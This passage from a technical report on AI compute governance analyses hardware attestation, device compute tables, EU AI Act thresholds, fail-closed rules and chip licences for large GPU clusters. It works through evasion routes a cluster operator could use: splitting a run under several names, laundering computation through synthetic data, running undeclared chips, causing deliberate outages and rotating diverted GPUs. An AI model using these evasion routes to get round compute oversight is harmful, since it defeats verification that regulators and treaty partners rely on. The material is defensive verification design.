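But the number of sessions rises with every restart. If 80 servers a day fail in the 98,304-GPU cluster and only their GPUs start new sessions, there will be about 162,000 sessions after 100 days, and the table will still be under 5 megabytes. If all 8,192 GPUs in the affected replica start new sessions after each failure, there will be about 66 million, and the table will be 1.8 gigabytes, several times larger than the 200- to 500-megabyte gradient messages in Meta's system.

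Petrie and Aarne suggest that intermediate devices could summarise the counts of whole groups. Alternatively, when a session ends, the statement for the next attestation epoch could record the session's final count. Every device could then replace its entries for ended sessions with a single total. All devices would have to do this at the same training step, or they might count some sessions twice.

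### Discarded work and late spares

B's missing 20 units matter for a rule that limits everything the cluster does, but not for one about the compute behind a finished model, provided the power loss erased the results. If every GPU in a synchronous job started a new session after a failure, the tables would omit all the work since the last checkpoint. In the earlier 90-day example with a failure every 18 minutes, that lost work comes to about 2 × 10²⁵ operations at 40% utilisation.

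A guarantee processor could avoid this by saving its latest count in non-volatile memory. When B returned as B2, it would report to the verifier's log that B1 had ended at 70. If heartbeats included the count, the log would have the count from the last heartbeat of any device that never returned.

The scheme can also miss compute spent on discarded training data. Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that it may miss work towards messages a device never sends, such as failed attempts to generate examples of reasoning. If one device generates 100 examples and then sends the best ten, its count already includes the work on all 100. But if 100 devices each generate one example and send it only if it passes a fixed test, the tables include only the devices whose examples passed. Final counts in the verifier's log would cover the other devices.

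If a spare server has run small jobs for 50 days and joins without restarting, its count includes those jobs, and the tables wrongly attribute them to the training run. This would add only about 10²² operations for eight GPUs at 40% utilisation, so the operator may not mind. The epoch sum, by contrast, counts a spare only from the day it joins, so an operator could train on the spares first and bring the results into the declared run. The verifier should therefore require a spare either to restart when it joins, which erases its data, or to bring its existing table with it.

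### One run continued under another name

Petrie and Aarne warn that a developer could present parts of one large training run as several unrelated runs, each below the limit. Neither an epoch sum nor a table that starts from zero would reveal this, because both omit the computation that produced the weights the second run loads. The size of the weights file wouldn't reveal it either, because one trillion parameters in 16-bit format take up 2 terabytes however much training went into them.

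In their scheme, data that leaves a job can carry a signed certificate containing the full table. If a checkpoint is exported with this certificate, the next job can add the earlier sessions to its own table without double counting. An operator who wanted to hide the connection would remove the certificate and load the checkpoint as ordinary outside data.

Changing a single weight produces a different hash, so comparing the first run's final hash with the second run's starting hash isn't enough. The verifier could instead require every run to start from either random weights generated from a recorded seed, which the verifier can reproduce with little compute, or existing weights that have a signed table. A model downloaded from another developer might have no table, in which case the verifier would need to enter an estimate of its training compute.

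### Outside data that contains earlier computation

A developer could also train a hidden model and use its outputs as training data for the declared one. Petrie and Aarne propose an audit or a delay for outside data, but both have significant drawbacks.

For an audit, the guarantee processor hashes the incoming data and records the hash and the amount in its table. The hash must later match a hash from an auditor who has checked that people produced the data, perhaps by tracing the sources of a random sample. If 0.1% of the documents came from a hidden model, a sample of 3,000 would have a 95% chance of including at least one.

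The auditor would still have to recognise synthetic data, which may be the harder problem. The European Commission excludes publicly accessible synthetic data from its compute estimates because it may be indistinguishable from other public data. If a developer published a hidden model's outputs on a website, an auditor might trace them to a source that looks ordinary. Accepting only pages that were online before a fixed date would make it harder to disguise outputs this way, but the model could not then be trained on anything more recent. The audit also gives an outsider access to training data that companies usually keep secret.

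To enforce a delay, an auditor confirms that it saw the data's hash a set time earlier, or the developer shows that the hash was already in a public blockchain. For a delay of only a few seconds, used to hinder parallel jobs, the guarantee processor could hold the data itself if it has enough memory. A five-second delay on a 100-gigabit-per-second connection would require about 63 gigabytes of memory.

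In Petrie and Aarne's example of a delay against successive runs, the system stops each run at 10²⁶ operations and delays outside data by three months. Reaching 10²⁷ operations would take ten restarts and at least 30 months. Without the delay, the example cluster could do the same amount of training in under ten months.

A long delay slows each model's training, but it doesn't keep the cluster idle. At 40% utilisation, the example cluster performs 10²⁶ operations in about 29 days. A developer with four models could train each in turn for 29 days, and the first would have waited almost three months by the time the fourth finished its turn. All four would reach 10²⁷ operations in about three years. The delay would also prevent honest developers from training on new research or recent conversations with users for three months.

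### How the EU counts compute

Under *Article 51* of the AI Act, a model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ operations, though the provider can contest this. The example cluster would reach that threshold in about three days at 40% utilisation, and it would take less than an hour and a half longer with 2% of its accelerators absent. An absence of that size therefore leaves no doubt about whether the declared run crosses the threshold.

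In 100 days at 40% utilisation, the 2,000 absent GPUs would stay below the threshold in 16-bit arithmetic (6.8 × 10²⁴ operations) but exceed it in 8-bit (1.4 × 10²⁵), because the European Commission counts all operations equally, whatever their format.

The guidelines' general rule is to count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, but there are several exceptions. The table compares the guidelines with Petrie and Aarne's scheme.

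| Type of work | In the EU estimate? | In the devices' tables? |
|---|---|---|
| Training steps that update the model | Yes | Yes |
| Earlier training of weights that the model starts from or merges with | Yes | If the weights have a signed table |
| Private synthetic data, including rejected examples | Yes | Unless the device sends nothing afterwards |
| Training a parent model whose outputs teach the new model | No | If the outputs have a signed table |
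| Evaluations and safety testing | No | If the device sends data to the run later in the same session |
| Repeating intermediate calculations to save memory | No | If the processor relies on hardware counters |

The last row can make a large difference. Each training step has a forward pass, which produces the model's outputs, and a backward pass, which works out how to adjust the weights. The forward pass takes about a third of the step's operations, so repeating all of it to save memory would increase the hardware count by about a third without changing the legal estimate. A verifier that compared the two numbers without allowing for this could wrongly accuse an honest provider.

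The guidelines don't specifically mention training steps lost in a failure. These steps don't contribute to the finished model, so they probably fall outside the general rule. A hardware-based estimate that multiplied GPUs by time would include them.

Providers may choose their own estimation method, as long as they believe the result is accurate to within 30%. On a report of 3.4 × 10²⁶ operations, the margin is about 10²⁶, or six times what the absent GPUs could have done in 16-bit at full speed. Near the threshold, a provider could honestly report 7.7 × 10²⁴ operations for a model that had reached 10²⁵.

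A 30% margin is reasonable for companies that estimate their own compute in good faith, often before training has finished. The European Commission expects them to document their assumptions, and since 2 August 2026 it has been able to fine them up to 3% of global annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A treaty partner would want a narrower margin and evidence that doesn't depend on the operator's judgement.

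The threshold may change. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably exceed it within months, and that experts and EU governments had called for an update. The AI Act allows the European Commission to amend the figure, but the Commission had not committed to doing so. If the threshold rose to 10²⁶, the 2,000 absent GPUs would need about four years to reach it in 16-bit arithmetic at 40% utilisation, so a 2% absence would matter much less.

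### Computation on undeclared devices

The epoch sum covers only devices on the membership list. An operator with 10,000 undeclared H100s could perform 3.4 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days at 40% utilisation without changing the sum.

Device tables have a similar limit. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) explain in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* that guarantee processors could combine their records to support a claim that a model took fewer than a certain number of operations to train, without revealing the exact number. They could also support a claim that no model above a threshold had ever been trained on a particular set of devices. Both claims depend on which devices have guarantee processors. Work done elsewhere appears in the tables, as outside data, only if its results enter the declared cluster, so a hidden model that the operator kept separate would leave no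 entry.

Shavit noted in 2023 that companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many without the security features his scheme needs. Governments might be unable to upgrade these chips or even find them. He concludes that such chips set a minimum size for the training runs a verifier can reliably detect. With 10,000 H100s unaccounted for, a verifier could not rule out a hidden run of 3.4 × 10²⁵ operations every 100 days, even if every declared GPU attested without a gap.

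## Continuing or stopping work when attestation fails

A verifier that finds a missing report or an unexplained gap needs a rule for what the cluster may do until the problem is resolved. A system fails open if work continues when attestation fails, and fails closed if work stops. Attestation can fail because a device sends an invalid report or because no valid report arrives by the deadline, and the rule can treat these cases differently. The rule must also specify how much work stops and how soon. If a verifier immediately removes a GPU that has stopped reporting but lets the others keep training, the rule is fail-closed for that GPU and fail-open for the job.

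### From a log entry to a disabled chip

There are many possible responses between ignoring a failure and shutting everything down:

| Response | Cost of a false alarm | What a violator can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Log only | Almost none | Keep working until someone reads the log |
| Alert | Staff time on both sides | Keep working until someone acts |
| Exclude the device | The operator loses a server and perhaps a few minutes of the job | Use the device outside the job |
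| Refuse new members | The operator can't replace failed hardware, so the job shrinks | Use the members already in the cluster |
| Grace period | None for the operator if the problem ends in time | Work unverified until the period ends |
| Reduced speed | The operator and its customers lose time | Continue at the lower speed |
| Halt the job | The operator loses the whole cluster's output | Start another job, unless the GPUs also lose their link keys |
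| Disable the chip | The owner loses the chip, perhaps permanently | Use other chips |

The last column applies only if the alarm sounds. If it doesn't, the choice of response makes no difference, and the violator can use the device until another check finds it.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes chips that would shut down or run at reduced capacity when their permission expires. Reducing capacity mainly delays the work. At 40% of peak speed, the cluster of 98,304 H100s performs 10²⁵ operations in about three days. At a tenth of that speed, it would take about 30 days, which may be long enough for an investigation.

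Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for international AI agreements. Four include kill-switches, three include licences enforced by firmware, and two include limits on chips' speed or number formats. Permanently disabling chips requires a very low rate of false alarms. If one tamper sensor in 1,000 misfired each year, the cluster would lose 98 working GPUs a year, on top of the roughly 440 that would fail permanently at a rate of 0.45%.

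### Halting the job or excluding one device

If a server fails every 18 minutes and each repair takes three days, 240 servers are absent on average. If failures are independent, the chance that none is absent is e⁻²⁴⁰, or about 1 in 10¹⁰⁴. A job that required every declared member to be present would in practice never start.

A milder rule would halt the job only at each new absence, until the verifier cleared it. Restarts already leave a synchronous job 8 of every 18 minutes for training. If the verifier took another 5 minutes to clear each absence, the cluster would train for 3 minutes in every 18, or 17% of the time. If it took 8 minutes, no training time would remain.

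Excluding single devices loses much less compute because a broken GPU has already left the job. The verifier only has to withhold the GPU's link keys until it attests again. The cluster is missing about 2% of its GPUs, as it would be without the rule.

Excluding a GPU that is still training wastes more compute. With Meta's FT-HSDP system, removing it would stall the whole cluster for about 3 minutes and its replica for another 7, wasting about 5,900 GPU-hours. If every GPU attested once a day and 0.1% of the checks failed by mistake, 98 GPUs would be wrongly excluded each day, wasting about a quarter of the cluster's capacity.

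Two changes would avoid most of this waste. First, the verifier could repeat a failed check before acting, which would reduce false exclusions to about one every ten days if the errors were independent. Second, it could retry when a report is late but not when a properly signed report contains a forbidden firmware hash. FT-HSDP's communication software makes a similar distinction. It retries after timeouts and network errors but quits immediately after errors that usually indicate a bug or a hardware fault.

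If a GPU's report was only late, the verifier could also wait for the replica's next restart before excluding the GPU. With 12 replicas and a failure every 18 minutes, each replica restarts every 3.6 hours on average. Excluding the GPU during a restart would add almost no downtime, and a violator would gain only a few hours.

### Failures that affect every device at once

Excluding individual devices doesn't help when the attestation system itself fails. NVIDIA's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests* lists the expected results of such failures for confidential workloads in containers, and a second NVIDIA appendix with the same title covers virtual machines. In both, a key service releases a test key only after successful attestation. If the service is down, the workload fails closed with an error message that staff can act on. Staff should keep the request's identifier and the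 policy version as evidence.

These tests concern the release of keys, so a workload that already has its key could presumably keep running through an outage. In a large training cluster, this protection would not last long. Each failure makes a replica restart, and the replica could not rejoin without new keys. If failures are independent, the expected number of replicas still training after *t* hours is

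12 × e^(−*t*/3.6).

About nine would remain after one hour, four after four hours and one after eight. If a failure occurred every 51 minutes instead, about eight would remain after four hours. A rule that applies only to joining devices can therefore stop most of a cluster within a working day.

The table gives four shared causes, with suggested responses for a training cluster:

| Shared cause | Result in NVIDIA's lists | How to confirm the cause | Suggested response |
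|---|---|---|---|
| Outage of the verifier or key service | The workload gets no key | Logs of the service and of independent monitors | Let recently attested devices rejoin provisionally |
| Expired certificates | Attestation fails before key release | Anyone can read the expiry date | Renew early; allow a short, fixed overrun |
| Missing reference values | Verification fails and names the missing data | The chipmaker's publication record | Store the signed reports and check them later |
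| Firmware update with unapproved hashes | Attestation fails with a reason code | Comparison with the chipmaker's signed release | Restore the old version or approve the new one |

Provisional re-entry is risky because a rebooted GPU's firmware is unverified, so the GPU should attest as soon as the service returns. If it fails attestation, the verifier should treat everything it contributed in the meantime as unverified.

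Missing reference values are easier to handle. The verifier can still check a signed report later, so it can collect reports until the correct hashes arrive and then evaluate them all.

A bad firmware update is harder to judge. If thousands of GPUs report the same unknown hash, the operator may have installed a faulty release or tampered with all of them in the same way. Updating one replica at a time would limit the damage to about 8% of the cluster. It would also give the verifier time to compare the new hash with the chipmaker's release before the update spread.

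NVIDIA's lists also cover emergency ("break-glass") administrative access, which must not expose the model or its keys. A verifier could offer a similar override for attestation that lets the operator continue work for a few hours after a shared failure. Each use would leave a permanent record and count towards a total.

### Who benefits from an outage

A fail-open rule that lets all GPUs continue unverified whenever the verifier is unreachable rewards a prover for causing an outage. The prover could unplug a cable for four hours and gain about 393,000 unverified GPU-hours, enough for 5.6 × 10²³ operations at 40% of peak speed. Eighteen such outages would be enough for a hidden run of 10²⁵ operations.

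The length of a grace period should therefore depend on who controls the part that failed. If the verifier's server crashed, the verifier can confirm this from its logs and grant more time. If the prover's network failed, the lost hours should count against the prover's absence allowance. But a prover might secretly attack the verifier's server, so even outages on the verifier's side need a cumulative limit. This cluster can perform 10²⁵ operations in 71 hours of outage, whether those hours are continuous or spread over many short outages.

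Fail-closed rules let an outsider stop the cluster without breaking into it, by blocking the attestation service. At an assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour, each hour of downtime would cost nearly $200,000. The attacker might be a competitor or a criminal demanding payment. Under a treaty, it might also be the verifier, which could invent a technical problem to slow a rival.

Several independent approval servers would reduce both risks. If *k* of *n* servers must approve each device, a dishonest prover has to corrupt *k* of them to obtain a false approval, while an attacker has to disable *n* − *k* + 1 to block a genuine one. If three of five must approve, both numbers are three. Requiring all five would make false approvals harder to obtain, but any one server could then stop the cluster.

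### Licences that run out

A time-limited licence is a fail-closed rule with a delay. The chip works normally until its licence runs out, then stops unless it has received another. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, proposes a version that some existing chips might support after a firmware update:

1. A regulator signs a licence for one chip. It contains the chip's identity, a licence number and an allowance of clock cycles.
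2. When the chip starts, it checks the signature and identity, and confirms that the licence number is higher than any it has used before.
3. It records the number as used and adds the allowance to a meter.
4. The meter counts down as the chip runs. When it reaches zero, the chip halts and looks for another licence.

Petrie's example licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles. At 1.7 billion cycles per second, a plausible speed for an H100, this would last 6.8 days.

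Petrie and Aarne explain the main trade-off in choosing a licence's length. An operator could ignore new rules until its current licence expired, so a three-month licence could delay their effect by three months. Shorter licences reduce the delay but are more work to renew. The table compares one-week and 90-day licences for the example cluster, at 40% of peak speed:

| | One week | Three months (90 days) |
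|---|---|---|
| Renewals per day | 14,000 | 1,100 |
| Most the whole cluster could do after the last renewal | 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations | 3.0 × 10²⁶ operations |
| Most that 1,920 diverted GPUs could do on one licence each | 4.6 × 10²³ operations | 5.9 × 10²⁴ operations |

The one-week licence is short enough to prevent a large hidden run on the absent GPUs, provided that they can't obtain new licences, but stopping the whole cluster before it reaches 10²⁵ operations would require a licence of less than three days. A prover could also rotate its diverted GPUs, bringing each one back to attest and renew its licence before diverting it again.

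Petrie suggests that chips could store several licences to avoid unnecessary interruptions. One spare licence would protect the operator from an outage at the regulator for at least a full licence period, but it would also double the operations in the last two rows. Owners might also stockpile licences. To counter this, the regulator could require attested evidence that a chip has used its earlier licences before issuing more.

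Frequent restarts could also use up licences early. In Petrie's basic design, a chip loses the rest of its current licence when it powers off. FT-HSDP reboots a whole replica after each failure, which happens about 6.7 times a day per replica. If every reboot cut the power, each GPU would need about 6.7 new licences a day, however long each licence was supposed to last.

The chip might also run out of space to record used licences. Petrie suggests recording them in one-time fuses, but estimates that a chip may have only tens or hundreds of unused bits. If a chip had 100 bits and each licence used one, weekly licences would use them up in just under two years, and the reboots would do so in 15 days. Secure rewritable memory would solve both problems. Without it, the chip could request fresh authorisation each time it started, but a GPU that rebooted during an outage could not then return to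 service.

Firmware licences are also vulnerable to physical attacks. Petrie thinks such attacks might need expensive equipment and be difficult to repeat reliably on thousands of chips. That may deter a smuggler, but a state with its own chip laboratories would be harder to deter.

### Continuity or automatic limits

Operators have good reasons to want work to continue by default. Most missing reports have benign causes, and a mistaken halt can cost more than the hardware that failed. An operator that accepts a remote shutdown mechanism also gives the regulator power over its business and creates a target for attackers.

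Petrie and Aarne consider a partial safeguard, an irrevocable minimum set of rules that would always let the accelerator run at reduced speed. A guaranteed speed that was too high would remove most of the verifier's control, and one that was too low would be of little use to the operator. Fixing security flaws in these permanent rules would require the users' cooperation.

Verifiers want automatic limits because a prover could otherwise finish a forbidden run before a dispute is resolved. The example cluster reaches 10²⁵ operations in three days, while two governments could easily spend a month arguing about a missing report. An attestation system that relies on the operator to stop also can't enforce anything if the operator refuses.

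It seems best to automate responses that are local and easy to reverse, such as withholding one server's link keys. People should decide whether to halt a job or destroy a chip. Licences would set a deadline for that decision, because the cluster would eventually stop if the regulator didn't renew them.

### Anomalies without a label

Cankaya uses the term "attribution problem" for the difficulty of deciding who or what caused a failure. A hash mismatch could result from cheating, a random bit flip or a mistake in the checking software, and the mismatch doesn't show which. A covert adversary has little to fear from detection if the verifier routinely accepts technical excuses, but the agreement will soon collapse if the verifier treats every bug as a deliberate violation. Cankaya cites the mistaken intelligence about weapons of mass destruction in Iraq as a warning against escalating on ambiguous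 evidence.

In the model that Cankaya uses, a prover won't cheat if the chance of detection multiplied by the cost of exposure exceeds the expected gain. Excuses add another factor. Let *p* be the chance of detection, *a* the chance that the verifier attributes a detected violation to cheating, *L* the prover's loss if that happens and *G* its gain. Cheating doesn't pay if

*p* × *a* × *L* > *G*.

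If *p* is 90% and attribution is certain, the loss has to be only slightly larger than the gain. If the prover can explain away nine out of ten detections, the loss has to be more than 11 times the gain.

Strict rules can lead to false accusations even if investigators rarely make mistakes. The example cluster has 7,200 failures in 90 days. If investigators wrongly blamed the operator for one in 1,000 of them, an honest operator would face about seven false accusations per run.

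Cankaya recommends testing the system in advance to find its typical false positives. The two sides should also agree on a procedure in which disclosure increases until they can attribute the anomaly to technical error or malice. Cankaya doesn't specify the details, so this report derives the procedure below. The last column assumes 80 failures a day and exponentially distributed repair times averaging three days.

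| Time since missed report | What the operator must provide | What happens otherwise | Honest cases per day that last this long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | A valid answer to a second challenge | The device can't rejoin after its next restart | 80 |
| 1 hour | A leave record, error codes and a hash of the diagnostic data | The operator loses its grace periods | 79 |
| 1 day | A valid report from the test bench, or transfer to a monitored repair room | An inspector visits | 57 |
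| 14 days | The chip itself, or a repairer's signed receipt | The verifier refuses new members | 0.75 |
| 30 days | Answers to a joint technical panel | The panel decides without them | Under 0.01 |

Automation could handle the first two stages. Meta's diagnostic tool, which Salpekar and colleagues tested with about 1,500 deliberate failures, identified the correct server in 97.8% of cases and takes less than five seconds per analysis. The diagnostic data typically take up less than 1 megabyte per GPU, so a snapshot of the whole cluster would need under 100 gigabytes. The servers hold the data in memory only temporarily, so the operator should save and hash the snapshot within the hour. The operator could still falsify the data beforehand, but it could not change its account later to fit an inspector's findings.

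Some cases should start at a later stage. Cankaya treats a prover's inability to produce data matching an earlier hash as an outright failure, while a failed recomputation or a disagreement between the checking computers leads to an investigation. A signature from a GPU recorded as destroyed should also skip the first stages. A shared failure, such as an expired certificate, should count as one case rather than 98,304 separate ones.

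The panel may be unable to reach either of Cankaya's two conclusions, for example if a chip has burnt out and left no readable logs, so the procedure needs a third outcome, "unresolved". The verifier could then add the missing time to the operator's compute total, as if the hardware had been working on a forbidden run. An eight-GPU server absent for 30 days would add about 8.2 × 10²¹ operations, less than 0.1% of a limit of 10²⁵, so a few such cases would matter little to an honest operator. About 1,200 would use up the limit, and the verifier could then refuse to renew the cluster's licences without having to prove intent.
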